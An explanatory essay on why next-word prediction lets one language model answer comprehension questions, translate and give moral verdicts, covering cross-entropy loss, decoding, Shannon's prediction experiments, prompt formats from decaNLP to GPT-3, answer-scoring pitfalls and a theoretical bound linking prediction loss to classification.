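# Why next-word prediction makes comprehension, translation and moral judgement look like one task in language models

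## What does a language model predict, and how does that become an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the model to predict how existing text continues, using trillions of words, most of them from the web. The same model, usually after some further training, can answer questions about a passage, translate it into French and say whether someone in it acted wrongly. Most people would consider these different skills. A teacher can check a comprehension answer against the passage and a translation against the source sentence, but it is far from clear what to check a moral judgement against. It is therefore puzzling that training on one task produces all three skills, and this raises the question of whether they are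 as different as they look.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, though the task is usually called next-word prediction. Before text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had 50,257 entries, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. English tokens are mostly whole words, often with a space attached, because so much of the training text is in English. Words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia").

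Given the words "So long and thanks for", a language model returns a probability distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a number so that the numbers add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate piece of software then picks one of the four.

A model that rates only the next token also rates whole texts, thanks to a rule from elementary probability theory. Write a text x as a sequence of tokens s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_n. The chain rule states that

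p(x) = ∏ p(s_i | s_1 … s_{i-1})

where ∏ means "multiply together, for every i from 1 to n" and the upright bar means "given". The probability of the text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The rule involves no assumption about language. It holds for any probability distribution over sequences whatever, so a model gives up nothing in principle by going one token at a time.

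The rule also gives the probability of part of a text given what comes before it. For example, the probability of a French sentence as a reply to a request is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the request and the French tokens before it. Any regularity that links a question to its answer, or an English sentence to its translation, can therefore show up in the probabilities of individual tokens.

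### What training improves

Base models are trained using the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the tokens of the text.

L = −(1/n) ∑ log p(s_i | s_1 … s_{i-1})

A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. In base-2 logarithms, each halving of the probability adds one unit, called a bit, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

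Take the five-token sentence "The dog chased the cat". The probabilities below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it (invented) | −log₂ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The costs add up to 17 bits, and the loss is 17/5, or 3.4 bits per token. Multiplying the five probabilities, as the chain rule requires, gives 1/131,072, which is 2 to the power −17. The loss is thus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence with its sign reversed, divided by the number of tokens. If training raises the probability of "chased" from 1/32 to 1/8, the loss falls to 3.0 bits and the whole sentence becomes four times as probable. (Programs normally use natural logarithms, which would turn 3.4 into 2.36. Only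 the unit changes.)

In training, the network receives the beginning of a text and produces its distribution for the next token. A program computes the loss from the token that really follows, works out how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, would affect that loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. At the next position, the network again receives the true text so far, even if its own prediction was wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. Developers can train on so much text because it supplies the right answer at every position, without anyone having to label it.

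The loss on "cat" depends only on the quarter of the probability that went to "cat". Whether the rest went to "squirrel" and "postman" or to "of" and "seventeen" doesn't affect the loss at that step, but it matters a great deal over many texts. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that after a certain context "cat" follows three times in four and "squirrel" once in four. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.81 bits at that point. A model that gives them even odds has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that puts 0.99 on "cat" and 0.01 on "squirrel" averages 1.67 bits, because its loss is so high when "squirrel" does appear. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the kind of text it trains on, and it doesn't depend on whether those continuations are true.

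### From the context to the scores

The network that turns a context into probabilities is usually a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The vector for "bank" may therefore come to reflect a river mentioned two sentences earlier. Older recurrent networks had to carry everything forward in one running summary, but attention gives each position direct access to all the input it may use, as Jumelet (2024) explains in *Finding Structure in Language Models*. The network uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute one score for every token in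 the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

### From the scores to an answer

Suppose someone types "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" into a chat window. The software assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will continue, usually by putting the developer's standing instructions before the question. It splits the prompt into tokens and runs the network, which should give "Charles" a high probability. A selection routine picks a token, the software appends it to the prompt, and the network runs again on the longer text, where "Darwin" is now very probable. The loop continues until the routine picks a special token that marks the end of the response. This basic loop never removes a token, so each one picked becomes context for all the later ones,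 just as the user's words do.

The way the routine picks each token affects the quality of the text. It could always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive, and the same prompt always yields the same output. The routine could instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. But there are many odd tokens, each very improbable, that together carry enough probability that the routine picks one fairly often and produces a strange sentence.

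A common compromise is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes the choice nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question. Researchers can avoid this randomness by comparing the probabilities of possible answers directly instead of sampling a reply. For example, to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin put the sentence in a prompt that ends just before the verdict, then check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. People call both the result of this comparison and a sampled reply the model's answer, but the two can differ.

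A base model is trained only to predict existing text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. For example, an early GPT model given "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." A post-trained model is trained further to make it an assistant or a reasoning model, using examples of good responses, preferences between responses and often problems with checkable solutions.

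### Shannon's experiments

Modelling language by prediction is much older than these networks and goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wanted to know how far the statistical structure of messages could reduce the channel capacity needed to send them. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a source of text as a process that emits one symbol after another with certain probabilities, and generated a series of samples to show how such a process could approximate English. Choosing among 27 equally likely symbols, the letters and the space, produced gibberish beginning "XFOML". When each letter depended on the two before it, pronounceable near-words such as "GROCID" and "DEMONSTURES" appeared. When each word depended on the word before it, the output included "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

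Shannon generated his samples by hand. To continue from a given word, he opened a book at random, read until he found that word, and wrote down the word after it. He then looked for the new word on another page. Using more of the preceding words to choose each new one would have produced better English, but he wrote that the labour became enormous at the next stage. In his last sample, each word was chosen using only the word before it, whereas current models can use hundreds of thousands of preceding tokens.

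In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person do the predicting. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and after each wrong guess was told the right letter before going on. The subject guessed 89 of the passage's 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69 per cent. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a variant, the subject kept guessing until they found the right letter. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five.

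More context made the next letter easier to guess. The best guess without any preceding letters is a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

Shannon used the guess counts to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about the next letter for someone who predicts as well as possible. He put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits with a context of about 100 letters, compared with about 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. He acknowledged considerable sampling error, and his proof of the lower bound assumed an ideal predictor, which his human subjects were not. Language models are trained to reduce cross-entropy loss, which on average cannot fall below the entropy of the text. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because the context leaves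 some uncertainty about what comes next.

Jurafsky and Martin describe the first stage of training as much like a round of Shannon's game, except that each correction changes the model's weights.

### Four things to keep apart

Shannon wrote in 1948 that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That is true for a telegraph company, which has to deliver a message whatever it means, but people who ask a language model questions care what the reply means. So when someone says that the model "only predicts the next word", it helps to ask which of four things they are talking about.

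The claim that a language model predicts the next word may be about its training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. For a base model, this is the cross-entropy loss. The objective explains how the weights got their values, but not what steps the trained network takes to reach a good prediction.

Those steps are the internal computation, which is everything the network does between receiving the text and producing its probabilities. Jumelet borrows a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between what a system does and how it does it. The distinction applies here because two networks could reach the same loss through different computations, and a single network might also use different computations for a sum and a French verb. We can find out only by examining the networks themselves.

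With a text interface, every task goes in as text and comes out as text. This is convenient, but it unifies the tasks in only a rather shallow way. A solicitor and a doctor may both answer enquiries by letter, but law and medicine are still different subjects.

The standard of correctness is whatever settles whether an answer is right: the passage for a comprehension question, the source sentence for a translation, perhaps an argument for a moral verdict. It is independent of the model's probabilities. "Darwin" is the right answer because Darwin wrote the book, and it would still be right if the model had given it a probability of one in a million. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when someone asks whether a character in a story was wrong to lie, the 0.9 is how likely that word is at that point in the text. Two readers who accept the figure can still disagree about whether the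 lie was wrong.

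## How are reading, translating and judging all turned into text continuation?

Anna promised to feed her neighbour's cat over the weekend. She forgot, and the cat went hungry until Monday. A reader might ask who forgot, what the story would be in French, or whether Anna did anything wrong. To get any of these answers from a base model, the reader enters the story and adds a line that the answer would naturally follow.

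### One story, three prompts

The table gives three such lines and the most probable next tokens after each. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity every word counts as one token.

| Line added after the story | Most probable next tokens (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question: Who forgot to feed the cat? Answer: | Anna 0.85, She 0.05, The 0.03 |
| The same story in French: | Anna 0.90, La 0.02, Le 0.02 |
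| Question: Was it wrong of Anna to forget? Answer: | Yes 0.55, No 0.15, It 0.12 |

All three distributions cover the same vocabulary, which isn't divided into names, French words and verdicts. "Anna" is the most likely next word in two of them, once as the answer to the question about who forgot and once as the first word of a translation. The predictions differ at the next step, where a full stop is likely after the answer and "avait" is likely in the translation, as in "Anna avait promis" ("Anna had promised").

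One way to get an answer is to generate it token by token. Greedy decoding would give "Anna", a French version of the story, and "Yes". Sampling would give "Yes" only 55% of the time, and a reply starting with "It", perhaps "It depends", about one time in eight.

The other way is to compare the probabilities of fixed candidates. With "Yes" and "No" as the candidates, "Yes" is ahead by 0.55 to 0.15. Rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.79 to 0.21, which looks like a firmer verdict than the original distribution supports because it leaves out the 30 per cent of the probability that went to other words.

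Comparison works for longer candidates too. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the model rates "Elle a oublié" ("she forgot") above "Elle a refusé" ("she refused") as the start of the second French sentence. If "Elle" has probability 0.8, "a" then has 0.7 and "oublié" then has 0.6, the chain rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336. If "refusé" has only 0.001 in the same place, "Elle a refusé" gets 0.00056, so the correct translation is 600 times as probable. In practice, programs add logarithms because the products for long answers become inconveniently small. Researchers still use this method. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which compares models that read single bytes with ones that read ordinary tokens, ranks candidate answers by the sum of their log-probabilities.

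Such a comparison disadvantages longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number that is at most one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore usually compared probabilities per token when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

### From separate systems to one format

*Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022) describes traditional language systems as assemblies of components that different people had usually developed independently. These often formed a pipeline in which early stages found the names and sentence structure, later stages extracted some of the meaning, and a program built for one purpose acted on the result. Translation systems were separate and relied on parallel text, which is the same content in two languages. In 2010, someone with Anna's story would have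 needed one program to find out who forgot and another to translate it into French, and would probably have found nothing for the moral question. Neural networks improved the individual systems from about 2013, but engineers still trained a model for each task on examples labelled for that task.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced decaNLP, a benchmark that presents every example from ten existing tasks as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence from a TED talk and the question asks for a German translation. For sentiment analysis, the context is a film review and the question lists the permitted answers, positive and negative. Other tasks include summarising news articles, turning English into database queries, and relation extraction, which means finding a fact of a given kind in a text, such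 as who illustrated a book. None of the ten tasks involves moral judgement, and the best-known moral datasets came later.

The team trained a single network on all ten tasks. It generated each answer word by word, taking each word from the context, the question or a general vocabulary. It was given no training signal for which source suited which task. It still learned to copy mainly from the context for reading questions, to copy from the question, which lists the permitted answers, for sentiment, and to use the vocabulary for German. In the answers the team sampled, German words appeared only in translations. When the team replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", performance fell only slightly.

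However, sharing one network reduced performance. McCann and colleagues also trained the same architecture on each task separately, so the results can be compared directly. The scores below run from 0 to 100. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, while BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap in words and short phrases with a human translation or summary.

| Task and measure | Trained on this task alone | Trained on all ten |
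|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), F1 | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| English to German, BLEU | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Summarising news, ROUGE | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Database queries, exact match | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Relation extraction, F1 | 15.6 | 28.0 |

Joint training lowered eight of the ten scores. The comparison is a little unfair to the joint network, because the ten separate networks have ten times as many weights in total. Still, translation lost more than a third of its score, and if reading and translating were the same skill, practice at one should have helped the other. Relation extraction improved a lot. Its test asks about kinds of relation that are missing from its training examples, so practice at answering other questions about passages could plausibly help.

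Google's T5 treated every task as turning input text into output text, without phrasing it as a question. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) put a short label in front of each input. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learned to produce "Das ist gut." For classification, it had to write the name of the right category. It could have written "hamburger" when the valid answers were "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The team would have counted that as wrong, but never saw it happen. They even used text output for rating how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5. They rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write the digits, so 2.57 became the text "2.6".

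T5 used the same text format and network design for reading and English-to-French translation, but first training it on English text improved only the reading. Raffel and colleagues trained the model to fill in missing stretches of English text, then mostly trained a separate copy for each task. The first stage raised exact-match accuracy on the SQuAD reading test from 50.3 to 80.9 per cent. English-to-French translation scored 39.8 BLEU with or without it, because there was so much French training data that the first stage could add little.

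### Writing the task into the text

A few months before T5, Radford and colleagues had tried GPT-2 on tasks without any labelled training examples. They described a system built for one task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. That isn't enough for Anna's story, where "Anna", a French paragraph and "Yes" are all good outputs, depending on what someone wants. A general system has to estimate

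p(output | input, task)

Engineers had often built the task into the network's design, for example by giving each task its own components. But a task can also be stated in words. Radford and colleagues wrote a translation example as "translate to french" followed by the English text and then the French text. The task and the input are then both earlier tokens, and a language model already estimates the probability of later tokens given earlier ones.

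"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" argues that ordinary language modelling could, in principle, teach a model the same tasks as supervised training. Supervised training counts the loss only on the answer's tokens, while language modelling counts it on every token. Since the answer is part of the sequence, a model with the best possible probabilities everywhere also has the best possible probabilities for the answer. The argument assumes a perfect predictor trained on text that contains such sequences. In a small preliminary experiment, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

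Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's reading comprehension on CoQA, a set of passages with conversations about them, in which later questions can depend on earlier ones. They gave the model the passage, the conversation so far and the cue "A:", then used greedy decoding. It scored 55 F1, which equalled or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question–answer pairs. Humans score about 89. But when the team inspected the answers, they found that GPT-2 often relied on simple retrieval heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. That heuristic gets Anna's story right because hers is the only name in it. Adding a second named character, such as a neighbour called Boris who remembered to water the plants, would make the story a better test.

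For summarisation, the cue was "TL;DR:", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", which people often put before a summary. GPT-2's average ROUGE score was 21.4 with the cue after a news article and 15.0 without it. Since the article and the model were the same, the difference shows that a few characters can change which task the model performs. But GPT-2 did both summarisation and translation poorly. Its summaries scored only slightly higher than three random sentences from the article (21.0) and well below the first three (31.6).

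Brown and colleagues later tested GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In their few-shot tests, the prompt typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by a new case to complete. To have the model judge Anna, one would write out other stories, each with its question and verdict, then add her story and its question. The weights don't change, so the examples affect the answer only as part of the text that the model continues.

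GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 on CoQA with no examples and 85.0 with several. Examples made more difference when the form of the answer was unclear. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the text indicates that the word must be the last, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved examples in front. Accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent with several examples but fell to 72.5 with only one, perhaps because one was too few to show the pattern.

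In French-to-English translation, including one example in the prompt raised GPT-3's score from 21.2 to 33.7 BLEU. A single pair of sentences can hardly teach French, so the example must mostly have shown the model what to do with French it could already handle. Brown and colleagues left open whether, in general, a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. A clear format was not always enough. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, and the team tried several other phrasings without success.

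These results are now out of date. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested an open base model with 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3. It scored 94.5 on SQuAD, where the joint decaNLP network had scored 70.8. The two tests were set up differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The leading commercial models are stronger still, and people routinely use them to summarise documents. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, has also made worked examples unnecessary for most everyday requests.

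The CoQA results in *Olmo 3* are odd, though. The 32-billion-weight model scored 96.4 when it chose among listed answers and 74.1 when it wrote its own, which is below GPT-3's score from 2020. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, scored 95.8 and 12.4. Choosing an answer is easier than writing one, but surely not by that much. Most likely, Gemma's written answers were not in the form that the scoring expected, so the 12.4 alone would wrongly suggest that the model could barely read.

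### When wordings compete

Comparing candidates avoids badly formed answers but creates another problem. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) discuss a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person picks the whirlpool bath. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because the phrase is rare, so "puddle" may beat it. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Different wordings of one answer share a fixed amount of probability, and the test counts only one of them.

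The same thing could happen with Anna. Suppose the prompt ends "Forgetting the cat was", and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.40, "careless" 0.15, "fine" 0.05 and "blameworthy" 0.02 (invented numbers again). An experimenter who offers only "fine" and "blameworthy" will report a lenient judgement of Anna, even though the three critical words have a combined probability of 0.57.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each candidate's probability by its probability after a neutral cue.

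score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | neutral cue)

This measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, instead of how common the wording is. If "fine" has probability 0.02 after "It was" alone and "blameworthy" has 0.0001, their scores are 2.5 and 200, so "blameworthy" ranks first. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent. It can also unfairly penalise answers that suit many different questions, because they are already probable after the neutral cue.

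Another remedy is to list the options in the prompt. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition cannot change the answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55. With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. Yet accuracy did not always improve, since a model can learn from the prompt which answers are allowed and still choose the wrong one. For some base models, accuracy dropped substantially.

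When the prompt lists the answer options, an experimenter can compare the probabilities a model gives to their letters, A to D, instead of to their wordings. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, gave 22 models the same questions in both forms. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the models averaged 63.6 per cent by letter and 40.1 by wording. On HellaSwag they averaged 34.4 by letter, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and 70.8 by wording. Including up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Lee and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag resembles the continuation of ordinary text, which is what the models trained on, while many exam questions make sense only if one can see all the options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, points out that scoring each wording separately cannot properly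 handle "none of the above". A test score therefore depends on both the model and the format, and a low score may be due to either.

### Format, task and reduction

Even if every format worked perfectly, the tasks could still be different. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, made this argument about question answering. Answering "What is 2 + 3?", "What is the sentiment of this sentence?" and "Who killed JFK?" takes arithmetic, a judgement of tone and historical knowledge, respectively. They wrote that "just about the only unifying element between them is the question mark".

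To check whether a task requires understanding the question, they suggested replacing each question with a number and seeing whether the task changes. If a dataset asks for the sentiment of every review, the question could be "1" throughout and the task would be the same. Likewise, "put it into French" could be "2" and "was it wrong?" could be "3", as long as every story gets the same question. But a question like "who forgot to feed the cat?" changes with the story, and a system has to understand it to answer. The test also helps explain why Raffel and colleagues found that the exact wording of T5's labels made little difference. A model trained on thousands of examples with the same label can treat that label as an arbitrary code.

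Gardner and colleagues thought a question format was useful in some cases, for example when people naturally have questions or when a researcher wants to test a system's understanding of a passage in many ways. They doubted that it was a good way to share skills among very different tasks, and cited decaNLP's losses. A shared network with a separate output component for each task seemed more promising to them. That prediction now looks wrong, as today's general-purpose models handle nearly everything through one text interface. And since users can ask for anything, no numbered list of tasks could replace their requests. But the argument didn't depend on the prediction, because arithmetic and judging tone are different tasks even though a single model may do both very well.

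A related dispute concerns the word "reduced". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In computer science, a problem A reduces to a problem B if there is a procedure that turns any case of A into one or more cases of B, and turns correct answers to those into a correct answer to A. Multiplication reduces to squaring, for example, because

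ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

You can multiply 7 by 5 by squaring their sum, 12, and then squaring each number, which gives 144, 49 and 25. Subtracting the last two from the first leaves 70, and half of that is 35. The formula works for any two numbers, so anyone who can square, add, subtract and halve can get every product right.

Prompting converts a question into a prompt and the predicted tokens back into an answer, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose most people who write about forgotten pets are forgiving, so a perfect predictor gives "No" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether Anna was wrong. That prediction is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether Anna was wrong. A perfect predictor could also give a wrong answer to the question about who forgot if the prompt looked like a careless pupil's work, though in that case checking the story would reveal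 the error.

Shanahan's own reason for regretting the word was philosophical. Some readers had taken the original paper to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading and explains that the original paper was about how to use words such as "belief", not about what language models ultimately are. Shanahan writes that it would have been better to say "cast as" than "reduced to", and to avoid seeming to rule out calling the models intelligent. "Cast as" also describes the engineering more accurately, because anyone can write a question as a prompt, whether or not the most likely continuation is the right answer.

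## Why should predicting text teach a model more than word statistics?

Turning a question into a prompt only helps if the model's predictions depend on the information that determines the answer. Shannon's word-pair method also produced text by prediction, but it could not have answered who forgot the cat, because it used only how often one word follows another. Counting longer sequences would not have helped much. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 of them. Most long passages are therefore new, and a table of counts has no entry for them. A model that predicts them well must be using something they have in common with the training text, and the question is how much that can include.

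### The argument from the best predictor

The usual reason for expecting a lot from prediction is that people write text, and what they know, want and disapprove of affects the words they write. Suppose Anna's story goes on. On Monday she meets the neighbour on the stairs, and the neighbour speaks first. What the neighbour says depends on a fact that the story may not mention, namely whether the neighbour has been home yet. Probability theory gives the best possible prediction in such a case:

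p(w | s) = ∑ p(z | s) p(w | s, z)

Here w is the next word, s is the story so far, and the sum runs over the possibilities z for the hidden fact.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a neighbour who hasn't been home says "Thanks" first 60 times in 100, and one who has found a hungry cat does so once in 100. If the story makes it 90 per cent likely that the neighbour hasn't been home, the best probability for "Thanks" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.54. Adding the sentence "The neighbour had already seen the empty bowl" might cut the 90 per cent to 5 per cent, which would lower the best probability for "Thanks" to about 0.04. A model that gave "Thanks" the same probability in both versions would have a higher loss than necessary, so the model with the lowest possible loss must respond to evidence about what the neighbour knows.

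The hidden fact could also be the author's opinion of Anna, or how long a cat can go without food. The argument covers anything that affects the words, but only as far as it affects them. If an author keeps an opinion entirely out of the text, inferring it would not improve the predictions. The formula also specifies only the probabilities, and doesn't require a model to compute them using anything like an idea of the neighbour.

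Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls this process indirect acquisition and compares it to evolution, in which selection for replication produced animals that walk and fly. Nolfi argues that to predict what characters will say, a system should infer their goals from their behaviour and separate what has happened from what each character is aware of. But Nolfi adds that a system is less likely to acquire a skill the more indirectly that skill is linked to the training task. This qualification matters because the argument is about what a model needs to reach the lowest possible loss, and training may never reach it.

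The best-known illustration comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4 came out (transcribed in Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. He argued that a reader who gets better at predicting that name must be understanding more of the book. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes the general claim behind the example, that a network trained on prediction learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

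Predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel is a good example because every suspect's name fits the sentence grammatically, and the evidence is spread over hundreds of pages. However, a model could also do fairly well by knowing crime writers' habits, such as seldom making the first suspect guilty, or by having trained on a review that gave away the ending. A correct guess is good evidence of understanding only if we can rule out both of these explanations.

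Sutskever also described an experiment from before GPT-1, in which OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that corresponded to the review's sentiment. The training data didn't label reviews as positive or negative. Sentiment is easier to learn this way than the murderer's identity in the novel, because a reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout the review, whereas the murderer's identity may determine only a few words.

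In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues gave the most general version of the claim, that the best possible predictor of text would also be the best at any task written out in it. They called it "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks people demonstrate in ordinary web text, in order to predict that text better. They also pointed out that the difficulty was now whether training could reach the optimum in practice. GPT-2 did not reach it, and its loss on new text was still falling when they stopped training. If two models both fall short of the optimum, the one with the lower overall loss may still be worse at a particular task.

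### From the best predictor to a good one

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) shows what one can say about a model that is only close to the best at predicting text. The result covers text classification, which means sorting texts into categories.

Suppose we knew the true probability of every word that could follow a film review. We could classify the review as positive or negative by checking whether ":)" or ":(" is more likely to come next. This should work in principle, but both are improbable compared with words like "The" that start another sentence. It is better to add "This movie is" after the review and compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "good" and "boring".

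Both methods are examples of a weighted sum. Give every word w in the vocabulary a weight v(w), and compute

score(s) = ∑ v(w) p*(w | s)

where p* is the true probability of w after the text s. A positive score means a positive review. In the first method, ":)" has weight 1, ":(" has weight −1 and everything else has weight 0. In the second, praising adjectives have positive weights and critical ones negative weights, with "amazing" perhaps weighing more than "good".

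Saunshi and colleagues call a task *natural* if a weighted sum of this kind solves it well. More exactly, a task is (τ, B)-natural if there are weights, none larger than B in size, that give an average classification loss of at most τ. One suitable loss is the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1 and rises steadily as the score falls short of that, reaching 1 at a score of zero. The limit B matters because telltale words may be rare. If the probability of ":)" exceeds that of ":(" by only 0.01 after a good review, the weights have to be 100 in size to bring the score up to 1. If the total probability of praising adjectives exceeds that of critical ones by 0.25 after "This movie is", weights of size 4 are enough.

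Now replace the true probabilities with those of a language model whose cross-entropy loss is within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem states that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

where γ measures how well the training text covers the task. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which every text in the task is at least γ times as common in the training distribution as in the task itself. If reviews make up a thousandth of the training text and the task draws on the same reviews, γ is 0.001.

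The proof has three steps. First, we apply the weights that work for the true probabilities to the model's probabilities. The hinge loss changes by no more than the score does, so the extra classification loss is at most the average error in the score, which is at most the square root of the average squared error. Second, the average squared error on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all training text, because in the worst case every error falls on the task's texts. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the score for each text is at most 2B² times the excess cross-entropy loss on that text.

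The square root appears because the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat close to its minimum. In the earlier example, "cat" follows the context three times in four and "squirrel" one time in four. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 has an excess loss of about 0.006 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A model that gives it 0.65 has an excess loss of about 0.023 nats. Doubling the error in the probability nearly quadruples the excess loss, so halving the error requires cutting the excess loss to about a quarter.

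The table shows the second term of the bound for B = 4.

| Excess loss ε, in nats per token | Bound if γ = 1 | Bound if γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 17.9 |
| 0.0025 | 0.28 | 8.9 |
| 0.0000025 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

Cutting ε by a factor of four halves the bound, as the first two rows show. The first two figures in the last column are useless as guarantees, because a classifier that always scores zero has a hinge loss of only 1. A task that covers a thousandth of the text needs an excess loss a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, however, and Saunshi and colleagues expect a real model's errors to be spread more evenly.

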